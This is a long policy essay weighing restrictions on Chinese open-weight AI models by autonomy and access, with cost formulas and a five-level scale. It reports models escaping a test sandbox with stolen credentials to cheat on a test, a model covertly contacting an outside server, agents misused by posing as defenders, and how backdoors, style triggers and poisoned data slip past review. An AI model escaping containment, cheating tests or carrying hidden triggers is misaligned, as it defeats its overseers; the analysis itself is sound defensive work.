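This is a stronger reason to limit the number of users than to ban harmless uses one by one. A company that considers only its own $50 has no reason to limit its own use, but a government could limit how much of an essential service may depend on one model.

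A company also has little reason to count losses that fall on other people. Suppose a water company connects a model to its pumps, with the same q, d and saving as the infrastructure agent. An outage would cost the company $5 million in repairs and lost revenue, and its customers $200 million. The company's break-even probability is about 8.3 percent if it counts only its own loss, but about 0.2 percent if it counts everyone's. It might therefore accept a risk about 40 times greater than the public should. Liability for customers' losses would narrow the difference, though a small company could go bankrupt before it paid. The decision about uses like this one can't be left to the company that benefits.

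### Five levels of restriction

Restriction levels based on visible features of a use are harder to manipulate than levels based on each company's own values of q, L and d, because a vendor could get almost any answer by choosing convenient values. An inspector can check whether a machine has a network connection or an agent has an administrator's password without estimating the cost of an attack.

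The safeguards in the scale below change different parts of the formula. Isolation reduces L, because a model with no outside connection can't send data out or attack other systems. It can also reduce q by making it harder for an outsider to send the trigger. Human approval raises d if the person has the time and knowledge to notice a problem. Logging rarely prevents the first harmful act, but it can reduce L by helping the owner notice and stop a longer attack. Exclusion is for uses where these measures would still leave too much risk.

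| Level | What the model may do | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process ordinary text that someone supplies | Isolated machine; no tools; a person reads the output, or a wrong output does little damage | Summaries of public reports; sorting messages about lost luggage |
| 2 | Read internal or sensitive records, without changing them | Isolated machine; no more access than the employee who asks; logs; regular comparison of answers with the records | Assistant that searches company contracts |
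| 3 | Draft changes that take effect only after approval | Sealed workspace without passwords or keys; a qualified person approves every change; automatic security checks; a record of what the model wrote | Coding assistant for an internal website |
| 4 | Act without approval on systems whose owner can undo the damage | Short-lived credentials for a few listed actions; logs that the model cannot alter; a way to cut it off at once; separate permission for each use | Agent that runs overnight in a test environment |
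| 5 | Nothing: exclusion | None would be enough | Agent that manages a power network; model that acts as the only security check |

A company can often move a use down the scale by redesigning it. If the coding agent from the earlier example no longer has access to passwords and keys, L might fall from $20 million to $2 million, which raises the break-even probability from 3.3 to 33 percent. If an engineer then has to approve every change and d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected loss is $60,000 even if the model is certain to have a backdoor, which is less than the $100,000 saving. But the engineer's time could still cost more than the company saves, in which case the company should drop the Chinese model for economic reasons.

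The same improvement would not be enough to justify using the infrastructure agent. With d at 0.9, its break-even probability is still only about 0.33 percent, so the company would need to be confident that the chance of a backdoor is below one in 300. No available test could justify that confidence. Reducing L would help more, but it would mean preventing the agent from changing the live system, which its job requires.

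The levels assume a self-hosted copy. A company should use a developer-hosted service only for text it would be willing to publish. According to TechRepublic, the safest use is high-volume work with low-sensitivity data, clear monitoring and an easy way to switch to another model. These conditions are close to level 1, but the easy switch is a useful addition because it also limits dependence on the supplier.

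### Hard cases

#### A summarizer of sensitive records

An immigration office might want a model to summarize asylum claims on an isolated machine. The risk is easy to miss because the model has no tools and the records can't leave, so the use looks almost as safe as summarizing a magazine. Officials want summaries because they don't have time to read 200-page files, so nobody may notice if an important paragraph is missing. A backdoor could respond to the name of an ethnic group or a banned political party, which would appear in the files without any help from an attacker. The applicant would suffer most of the harm.

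Isolating the model therefore protects the applicant's privacy but not the decision. The office could reasonably use the model at level 2 to help officials find passages, provided they read those passages in the original file and regularly compare whole summaries with the records. If officials decide cases from the summary alone, the model is effectively helping to make decisions that nobody checks. That use should be at level 5, even though the model handles only text.

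The permitted version would save the office less time, which may make it less attractive than an American model. For old records that researchers only want to catalogue, a missing paragraph matters much less, so the same software could stay at level 2 with occasional checks.

#### A classifier that serves as a security control

A filter that labels each incoming email "safe" or "malicious" has even fewer ways to act than a summarizer, and it needs to read only one message at a time. But attackers choose what it reads. If they know the trigger, they can put it in an email and get a dangerous attachment labelled safe, so q could be 0.9 instead of 0.05. If the filter protects systems worth $10 million to the victim and other defences would stop 30 percent of attacks, the break-even probability is about 1.6 percent, lower than for the coding agent.

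A scale that counted only the files and tools the model can reach would put this filter at level 1, even though its label can let a stranger's program into a company's network. Access should therefore also include whatever the model's output lets someone else reach.

The company can avoid most of the danger by letting the model block messages but never clear them. Every message would still have to pass a filter from another developer, so a backdoor that labelled malware "safe" would gain the attacker nothing. A backdoor that blocked legitimate mail would be a nuisance, but employees would soon report it. The company can place this arrangement at level 2 or 3, depending on how much a blocked message matters.

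#### A coding assistant whose output a person reviews

Reviewed code seems to meet the condition for level 3, but it can run with access that the assistant lacks. An assistant with no passwords can write a login page that thousands of customers use, or a program that runs with an administrator's powers. The reviewer is the only safeguard before the code gets that access.

Review is also less reliable over many changes than over one. If a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching each flaw and the model inserts ten, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one gets through. The reviewer will almost certainly catch at least one too, but programmers often make security mistakes, so unless the flaw is obviously deliberate, the reviewer will probably correct it without suspecting sabotage. A record of what the model wrote would help someone notice that similar flaws keep appearing in one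 kind of code.

Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that code written for a startup today "may end up with a defense contractor tomorrow". He therefore considers the line between critical and ordinary uses unstable. This is a serious problem for a rule based only on the first user. It is less serious if the code comes with a record of which parts the model wrote, because the contractor can then review those parts again or replace them. But many companies keep no such record, and code copied between projects quickly loses its history.

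The right level for a coding assistant therefore depends on where the code will be used. Level 3 is reasonable for a page that displays the office lunch menu. Code that checks passwords, encrypts data or installs updates needs an independent security review, and a company that can't provide one should not let the model write that code. When nobody can predict where code will be used, as with a widely used open-source library, the company should assume that it will end up somewhere important.

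### Proposals between a ban and open access

Several analysts want something between a blanket ban and unrestricted use, but none of those discussed below sorts uses by autonomy and access as directly as the five levels do. They disagree about what to restrict, and some would still allow an uncertified or certified model to do dangerous work.

Remler wants test results to determine the restrictions. He opposes a ban now because it cannot recall weights already downloaded, and because businesses and allies would see a ban without published evidence as arbitrary. He wants the government to test Chinese models quickly and publish what it finds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but he says the department held the results for months. In a June 2026 report for the think tank CNAS, he had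 recommended that the department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release.

Remler next proposes standards for all models, American or foreign. Models would be tested for backdoors, ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and susceptibility to jailbreaks and to instructions hidden in the material they read. Commerce's standards institute cannot make such guidance binding, but he expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt it first and federal purchasers to follow. He estimates that a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. The cloud companies' own checks are currently limited. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

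Finally, the Commerce Department could use its power over foreign information and communications technology to restrict particular models, developers and uses, guided by the test results. Remler does not specify which uses. He describes the government's 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's products as one precedent. The department found that Russian law combined with the antivirus software's privileged access to users' computers posed an unacceptable risk, regardless of how well the product worked. Because that argument is about access, it applies much better to an infrastructure agent than to an offline summarizer. The other precedent, a 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, covers a category of technology rather than one company, and Remler thinks test results could supply the technical details for a similar rule on models.

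His plan relies too heavily on testing for backdoors. He lists them among the things testers can measure, but a model can pass every test and still have one. Tests for hidden instructions are more informative, and they matter most for agents that read outside material and can act on it. So the results could help set the conditions for levels 3 and 4, but a pass should not be enough to move a model out of level 5.

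Fedasiuk, writing for War on the Rocks, would base restrictions mainly on who hosts a model and where it processes data. He thinks an outright ban would be unenforceable because DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of sites, and that a broad one could cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. He would instead require models on American cloud services to meet minimum safety standards, and require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data. He would also bar federal contractors and organizations that handle controlled government information from using models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, countries designated as foreign adversaries.

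That contractor rule would stop an employee from sending a contract to DeepSeek's online service but would allow a copy of DeepSeek on an isolated machine, unlike the Homeland Security order. The rule protects well against data loss. But read literally, it would also allow a Chinese model hosted in the United States to run a contractor's network, because the data would never leave American servers. Fedasiuk's minimum standards would only partly fill this gap. His example is CAISI's jailbreak tests, which measure how readily a model helps criminals who ask, not whether it will sabotage an honest user.

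MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, listed five possible bases for an executive order on Chinese models. The closest to a restriction by use was a prohibition limited to critical infrastructure and high-risk uses. The others were a ban on government purchase and use, a restriction on the technology supply chain, an order under emergency economic powers, and pressure through federal contracts. Triolo was describing what the administration could do, and MacCarthy does not say that he recommended the narrower prohibition.

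The two parts of that prohibition could produce very different rules. "Critical infrastructure" usually refers to an industry, such as power or banking, so a ban throughout those industries would stop an electricity company from summarizing newspaper articles offline. "High-risk uses" could cover an agent with administrator credentials in any industry, including one at a small payroll firm that holds thousands of people's bank details. If officials defined high risk by autonomy and access, they could prohibit the dangerous uses at both companies and still allow the newspaper summaries. The industry would still affect L, because sabotage at an electricity company could harm far more people, but it would not decide the question by itself.

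Others would set the restriction by customer. Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wants to ban Chinese models for government agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He argues that audits of open-weight models provide only "limited assurances". That is true, but it is not a reason to give a contractor's offline summarizer a stricter rule than an agent at a private hospital. Government customers may be more likely targets, which would raise both p and q, but the hospital's agent can still do far more damage than the summarizer.

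Informal pressure could have a similar effect without any written rule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described an approach in which the government creates just enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off", while the large cloud companies continue to host Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*, his reason for sparing the cloud companies is that startups would otherwise move to "sketchier providers". That concern is sensible, but the pressure would affect companies according to how much they fear regulators. For example, a cautious bank might stop using a Chinese model for harmless summarizing, while a startup with no regulator gives the same model its customers' passwords.

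Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that every capable model, Chinese or American, pass the same safety tests to enter the American market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would continue after release so that regulators could withdraw a model if they found a flaw. This would address dangers that limiting one company's use of a model cannot prevent, such as the model helping someone build a weapon. But the proposal does not by itself distinguish between using a model to sort invoices and giving the same model control of a factory.

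## The case for grading uses without regard to origin

The five levels of restriction can apply to all models, not only foreign ones. A company could keep every AI agent away from its power network, have an engineer approve every coding assistant's changes, and let any model summarize public reports, regardless of who trained the models. Supporters of this approach argue that any powerful agent needs containment and any model's output needs checking. Once a company does both, they say, the developer's country adds little risk.

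### What its supporters argue

In *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, his column for the security and law site Lawfare, Uren (2026) took this view in response to the House chairmen's warning about risks that tests might miss. He wrote that organizations should allow for such risks when they deploy any AI system, "regardless of where they are made". He is also concerned about Chinese models in general, but he worries most that American developers will fail to compete with them.

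Security practitioners give similar advice. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security firm Flare, says buyers should examine every model as carefully as they would a cloud provider. He would ask where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the servers, how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently. A Chinese open-weight model can do better on the last question than a closed American one. Sai Molige of Forescout, another security firm, recommends that companies scan code meant for production "regardless of which model wrote it".

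The technology industry made its case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated July 24. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer cannot recall a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Nvidia separately said the risks of misuse "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

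The statement supports origin-neutral rules only indirectly. It compares open models with closed ones and never mentions China, so a government could accept all of it and still prefer American open-weight models to Chinese ones. Its demand for demonstrated harms counts against an origin restriction, because supporters of a ban point to possible sabotage rather than a proven case. But that standard works poorly for backdoors, because a backdoor might not be discovered until it is used in an attack.

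Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that the company also owns Hugging Face, where people download them. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has been the industry's most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. This applies equally to American and Chinese open-weight models.

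In the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues on legal grounds that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code" and treat different technologies even-handedly. He asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. But he accepts that the federal government may decline to buy particular models, so he is defending private companies' freedom to run them, not asking every buyer to ignore origin.

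Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, says the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. That is a good answer to the worry about data reaching China, but not to the worry about backdoors.

### American agents that broke into other companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off safeguards to measure their full ability, and it believed that the test environment was isolated. The models broke out through OpenAI's own infrastructure and then into Hugging Face's production systems, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. They did it to cheat on the test, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. In August Meta said that its AI had hacked another company too, according to a BBC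 report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, reject the common description of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue" and blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Chinese agents can overstep as well. In its release notes for Kimi K3, Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. A company that lets an agent reach important systems therefore needs to contain the agent, even if it fully trusts the developer.

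The incidents are not evidence about deliberate sabotage, since OpenAI did not want its models to attack Hugging Face and the published accounts describe no hidden trigger. The incidents also do not show that American agents are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because there is no comparable record of how often Chinese developers' agents escape from tests.

A weakness of the origin-neutral argument is that it assumes containment works. If OpenAI could not contain its own models in an environment it believed was sealed, an ordinary company may not be able to contain a sabotaged one, so the chance that a model has a backdoor still matters. Most companies have an easier task than OpenAI did, though, because they are not asking an exceptionally capable model to hack with its safeguards off.

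A hostile state can misuse an American agent without having trained it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations by passing the work off as defensive testing. However, the group was running the agent itself, whereas a backdoor might let an attacker take over an agent that a victim already uses.

Hugging Face's response to the break-in supports the origin-neutral view better. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. So it ran a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, on its own hardware and used agents built on it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days. A backdoor could have made the model omit an event, but a Chinese saboteur had no obvious reason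 to hide an attack by OpenAI's models. The realistic alternative was slower analysis by people, not a trusted American model, and the credentials the attacker had stolen might still have been usable in the meantime.

### How much the difference in p matters

An American model can contain a backdoor too. The case for considering origin is that the Chinese state could use the National Intelligence Law to press a developer to plant one, and might have a motive to trigger it. This argument requires only that Chinese models be somewhat more likely to contain a backdoor than the best alternative, not that most of them contain one.

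If p₁ is the foreign model's chance of having a backdoor and p₂ is the alternative's, the extra expected loss from choosing the foreign model is

(p₁ − p₂) × q × L × (1 − d)

as long as the chance of the trigger arriving, the possible loss and the chance of catching sabotage are the same for both. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures and supposes that p₁ is 2 percent and p₂ is 0.5 percent. The restricted coding agent is the earlier version without passwords or keys, whose changes an engineer must approve.

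| Use | Expected yearly loss if the model has a backdoor | With the American model | With the foreign model | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summarizer | $5,000 | $25 | $100 | $75 |
| Restricted coding agent | $60,000 | $300 | $1,200 | $900 |
| Coding agent with wide access | $3 million | $15,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Infrastructure agent | $240 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $3.6 million |

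The foreign model is four times as likely to have a backdoor in every row, yet this adds only $75 a year to the summarizer's expected loss. Restricting the coding agent reduces the extra loss from $45,000 to $900. So the origin-neutral claim is right for uses where a company has actually limited the model's access. But for the infrastructure agent, the extra expected loss of $3.6 million is far more than the $100,000 the company would save by choosing the foreign model.

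The American infrastructure agent has an expected loss of $1.2 million in the same example. A company should therefore decide whether any agent is valuable enough to justify that access before it chooses a developer. Banning Chinese agents but approving American ones without further checks would skip that first step, while allowing both under an origin-neutral rule would mean ignoring a large difference in expected loss.

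A company can consider origin and still use the foreign model. If it accepts an American coding agent whose safeguards catch half of all sabotage, the foreign agent's safeguards would need to catch seven-eighths for the expected loss to be the same. The company might let the American agent work overnight at level 4 but keep the foreign one at level 3, where an engineer approves each change. At level 1, the company could treat them alike.

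#### Complications

Agents also do harm by accident, so a higher chance of sabotage is only part of the comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, while leading American models completed 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in normal use. But the more capable agent could do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal, though it might also make fewer ordinary mistakes. If choosing the American infrastructure agent raised the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, its expected loss would rise by $1 million, offsetting more than a quarter of the $3.6 million.

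The original developer's country is also only a rough guide to p, because other people can change a model after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of two American models, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed as few as ten examples and spent less than $0.20 through OpenAI's interface. The experiment shows how little work it can take to change a model's behaviour, although weakening safeguards is different from planting a backdoor. An American model from an anonymous uploader could be more dangerous than a copy of Qwen downloaded directly from Alibaba. An origin restriction should therefore account for everyone who has altered the weights.

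The comparison also looks different outside the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to foreign users. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate those users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. A hospital in Germany might still think sabotage more likely in a Chinese model, but it would also have to consider that it could suddenly lose access to an American service, while weights on its own server would keep working.

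### The remaining disagreement

People who disagree about origin can still agree that the summarizer is acceptable and that no company should give an agent administrator credentials just because its developer is American. They disagree about how much more likely a backdoor is in a Chinese model than in the alternative, and whether a company's safeguards make that difference unimportant. The earlier break-even figures now apply to that difference. They are about 3.3 percentage points for the coding agent with wide access and 0.04 points for the infrastructure agent. A company would need to be very confident that Chinese and American models are almost equally likely to have backdoors to treat origin as irrelevant for the infrastructure agent.

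Proof that a developer had deliberately planted a backdoor in a released model would change the estimate most. Existing evidence is weaker. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. This is reason to suspect that a model's origin can affect its code, but it does not show that anyone intended the flaws. Researchers could test American models with prompts that mention subjects sensitive in the United States. If they found comparable flaws, the DeepSeek finding would look less like a sign of Chinese sabotage.

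Scanning both countries' open-weight models for triggers would help too, though more for some uses than others. Suppose a company thinks a Chinese model has a 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor and is certain that the American alternative has none. If a scanner that catches 70 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm finds nothing in the Chinese model, the company should lower its estimate to about 3.2 percent. That is just low enough to justify using the model for the coding agent. Using it for the infrastructure agent would be justified only if the scanner caught more than 99.6 percent of backdoors.

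Public training data would let outsiders look for poisoned examples directly. The programmer Simon Willison calls closed training data the "root problem". American developers would have to publish theirs too, so that buyers could compare American and foreign models. A developer could still leave poisoned examples out of the published data, unless outsiders could verify that the released weights came from that data.

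Researchers could get the most useful evidence about containment by planting different backdoors in otherwise identical agents, giving the agents realistic jobs inside test companies, and measuring how often the companies' ordinary safeguards stopped the damage. There would be much less reason to apply stricter rules to foreign models if the safeguards stopped nearly all of it, even when whoever planted the backdoors knew how the safeguards worked. If most of the sabotage succeeded, the difference in p would still matter for every agent with access to something valuable.

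## How much harm a model can do through text alone

An offline summarizer or classifier has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent with passwords. In the earlier example, the summarizer's expected loss was only $5,000 a year even assuming its model had a backdoor, but that figure was illustrative. Available measurements support a low estimate for most ordinary text, but give more reason to worry about politically sensitive text. A label or summary can also do much more damage if another machine acts on it.

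### What isolation rules out

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the attempt. According to The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, outside researchers suspected that the behaviour was a by-product of training, because Alibaba may have used exercises that routinely saved files to its own cloud. They also objected that Cohere's follow-up test steered the model towards this behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted.

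A company that has isolated its machine doesn't need to settle that argument, because the text can't leave the machine on its own, whatever the cause. A summarizer without tools couldn't have made the attempt. But isolation doesn't keep outsiders' text away from a model that reads customers' emails, and people still have to take the output off the machine to use it.

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that running a model locally does not contain its risks. He writes that a local copy of DeepSeek still has a political slant and is still vulnerable to malicious instructions in the text it reads. He also accepts that some uses are less dangerous than others. How much either flaw matters depends on which person or system acts on the output.

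### Summaries that omit or slant a fact

To measure slant in summaries, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets. They then compared each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini leaned slightly to the right of the others, while Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT did not differ significantly. Gemini's lean was only 0.003 to 0.005 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1.

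That is reassuring for ordinary news, but the researchers measured slant between the American left and right, not the treatment of subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Their score also compares whole texts, so a summary that left out one arrest could score almost the same as a complete one.

Most of the evidence on sensitive subjects comes from asking models questions rather than having them write summaries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports how four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four, even when the question concerned Estonia or Australia. Qwen and GLM did so much less often, except on Taiwan. All four gave clear answers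 about subjects such as food, geography and education, unless the question was about Taiwan.

About 68 percent of the slanted answers abandoned the question completely, which a reader would notice. Omissions are harder to spot. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek about 646 politically sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. But when they compared the model's reasoning with its final answers, they found sensitive facts in the reasoning that the model had reworded or left out of the answers. A model could also reword or omit facts when summarizing a document, though they did not test summaries.

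*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, a study of nine models, found that the gap between Chinese and other models narrowed on less sensitive prompts. The paper cautions that it did not show that Chinese regulation caused the gap. Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси* reports that when the models did answer, up to 22 percent of a Chinese model's answers were inaccurate, compared with at most 10 percent for any non-Chinese model. Two of the Chinese models had a rate of only 8 percent.

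Results from an online service may not apply to a downloaded copy. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 on the developer's website was more biased on China-related subjects than a mostly Western group of models, but the copy on Amazon's cloud was not. However, CEIAS cites another study, *R1dacted*, that found censorship in R1's weights when researchers ran them locally. Both findings could be right, because the first study scored bias and the second looked for censorship. An organization that plans to summarize foreign news offline should test the exact copy it will use.

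#### Language and the developer's country

A document's language can matter as much as the model's origin. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models that read both images and text.

| Models | State-aligned framing, English prompts | State-aligned framing, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% |
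| Non-Chinese | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The non-Chinese models produced this framing almost as often in Chinese as the Chinese models did in English. A study in *Nature* suggests that one reason is the presence of state-linked Chinese media in the text that AI models learn from. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* reports that chatbots answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. The researchers saw similar patterns across 37 countries. Replacing Qwen with an American model would therefore reduce the slant in an agency's summaries of Chinese newspapers, but probably not remove it.

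The slant can also appear in tasks that don't seem political. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) reports that some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, put official Chinese terms for Taiwan into routine work. He also found that a one-line instruction telling Chinese models they were working for a US company generally reduced their slant.

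#### Retraining

Nous Research, an American AI lab, retrained a Qwen model on about 53 million tokens. By the lab's own evaluation, the share of the model's answers containing propaganda fell from 22 percent to 1 percent, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. In *Guided Intelligence*, however, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found that developers struggled to remove the official framing. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models leaned less, but that the original lean could reappear.

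A user can measure this kind of slant before and after retraining, but can't measure a backdoor's effects until its trigger appears. Retraining might even activate the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger.

Slant is also concentrated in subjects that a company can list in advance, such as Taiwan, human rights and foreign policy. The company can send documents on those subjects to another model or have someone read them in full. A saboteur, however, could choose any subject. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by common words that ordinary users type, so a backdoor could work even in a summarizer that reads only a company's own files.

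### Labels that change when a trigger appears

Tests can miss a backdoor in a classifier, as they can in any other model. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) makes this point about the language models that companies now use to moderate posts and route support requests. Researchers had already put backdoors into classifiers that judged sentiment, topic, toxicity and spam.

The trigger can be a writing style rather than a strange word that a reviewer might notice. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) tested this kind of attack on two classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. A fraudster who knew the right style could write a complaint that looked normal to an employee but that the model always labelled "genuine".

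The researchers planted these backdoors themselves. Their experiments show that a developer could sabotage a classifier this way, but they are not evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek has done it.

Models' labels show ordinary bias, but it does not follow a simple national pattern. Zhang and colleagues also asked their four models to label 6,322 news articles as left, right or centre. On election stories, GPT's mistakes leaned right about twice as strongly as Qwen's or DeepSeek's. On stories about race, the mistakes of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini leaned left. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a DeepSeek model rated some texts lower when the researchers attributed them to a Chinese person, a bias that is unlikely to serve Chinese propaganda. A company that uses any model to grade applications should remove names and nationalities first.

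The company can also require the classifier to quote the words that justify each label. A reviewer who sees "genuine" beside an irrelevant quotation has a reason to look again. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* suggests that explanations help auditors find some backdoors, but an attacker who has planned for the audit can still get past it. Quotations can make routine labels easier to check, but the company still shouldn't rely on one model to clear payments or email attachments.

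### Text that another program acts on

A model's summary can carry instructions to software that has more access than the model. Suppose a company displays each summary on an internal web page. If the summary contains a script and the page doesn't neutralize it, an employee's browser may run the script with that employee's login. Spreadsheet formulas can cause similar trouble. An agent that reads the summary might also treat a sentence in it as an instruction, and the possible damage would then depend on the agent's access.

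The receiving program is the best place to stop this. It can display summaries as plain text and reject any label that isn't on a fixed list. A choice among 20 labels carries about four bits of information, too little for a command, while a 100-word summary can contain a complete one. A classifier is therefore safer than a summarizer here, provided the software checks its output.

An outsider may be able to exploit this route without a backdoor by writing an instruction to the model in a support ticket. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products, scores how well models resist such manipulation. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 81 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 47. The two Chinese models were 34 points apart, while Qwen and Claude were 12 apart, so a buyer would learn more from testing a particular model than from knowing which country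 it came from.

### Outputs that train a second model

Companies often use one model to write or label training examples for another. If the first model mislabels examples, the second will learn the mistakes. It may also pick up traits that no reader could find in the examples.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that they told a "teacher" model it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and they also showed it in a small Qwen model.

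A Chinese model may not pass on a backdoor in this way, for several reasons. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so using Qwen's output to train another copy of Qwen is riskier than using it to train Llama. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The researchers also gave the teacher its trait deliberately, and an obsession with cats can influence everything a model writes, while a backdoor has to stay hidden until its trigger appears.

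Openly poisoned examples are a more straightforward danger. A summarizer that writes 250,000 summaries a day could poison 250 of them by altering one in 1,000, and 250 poisoned documents were enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Anything subtler than the gibberish in that experiment might take more. The second model, which is trained on the summaries, may also have tools and a network connection that the summarizer lacks. A company should therefore apply the restriction level of the second model's job to that model's training data.

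### Malicious code in the model file

The risk of harmful programs hidden in model files has the most dependable remedy. F5 Labs reports that attackers have already hidden programs this way, and warns that a scan by the website hosting a file doesn't guarantee that the file is safe. It says the problem affects open-weight models in general, not only Chinese ones.

Malicious code in a model file usually runs when the file is loaded, and the safetensors format prevents this. If a developer offers only a pickle file, the company can open it on a disposable machine with no network connection, convert it, and move only the converted file to the machine that will run the model. The company should also keep using that exact version until it has tested a replacement.

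Isolation is the second defence, although malicious code on an isolated machine could still delete documents or alter summaries. If the machine is cut off from the internet but still on the office network, the code might also spread to other computers.

### A summarizer that handles 250,000 tickets a day

Suppose a company uses an isolated Chinese model to summarize 250,000 customer-support tickets a day. Employees use the summaries to answer customers, and reviewers compare a random 1 percent of them, or 2,500 a day, with the original tickets. The reviewers have to read the originals because a summary can leave out something important even when every statement in it is correct, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out.

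An error that affects one ticket in 10,000 will spoil 25 summaries a day. Each has a 99 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that reviewers see at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

The sample will probably miss the problem on any given day, but after 12 days it is about 95 percent likely to have included at least one of the 300 bad summaries. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad summaries they see, a 95 percent chance of catching one takes 24 days, by which time there have been 600. That may be acceptable if the error is a wrong delivery date.

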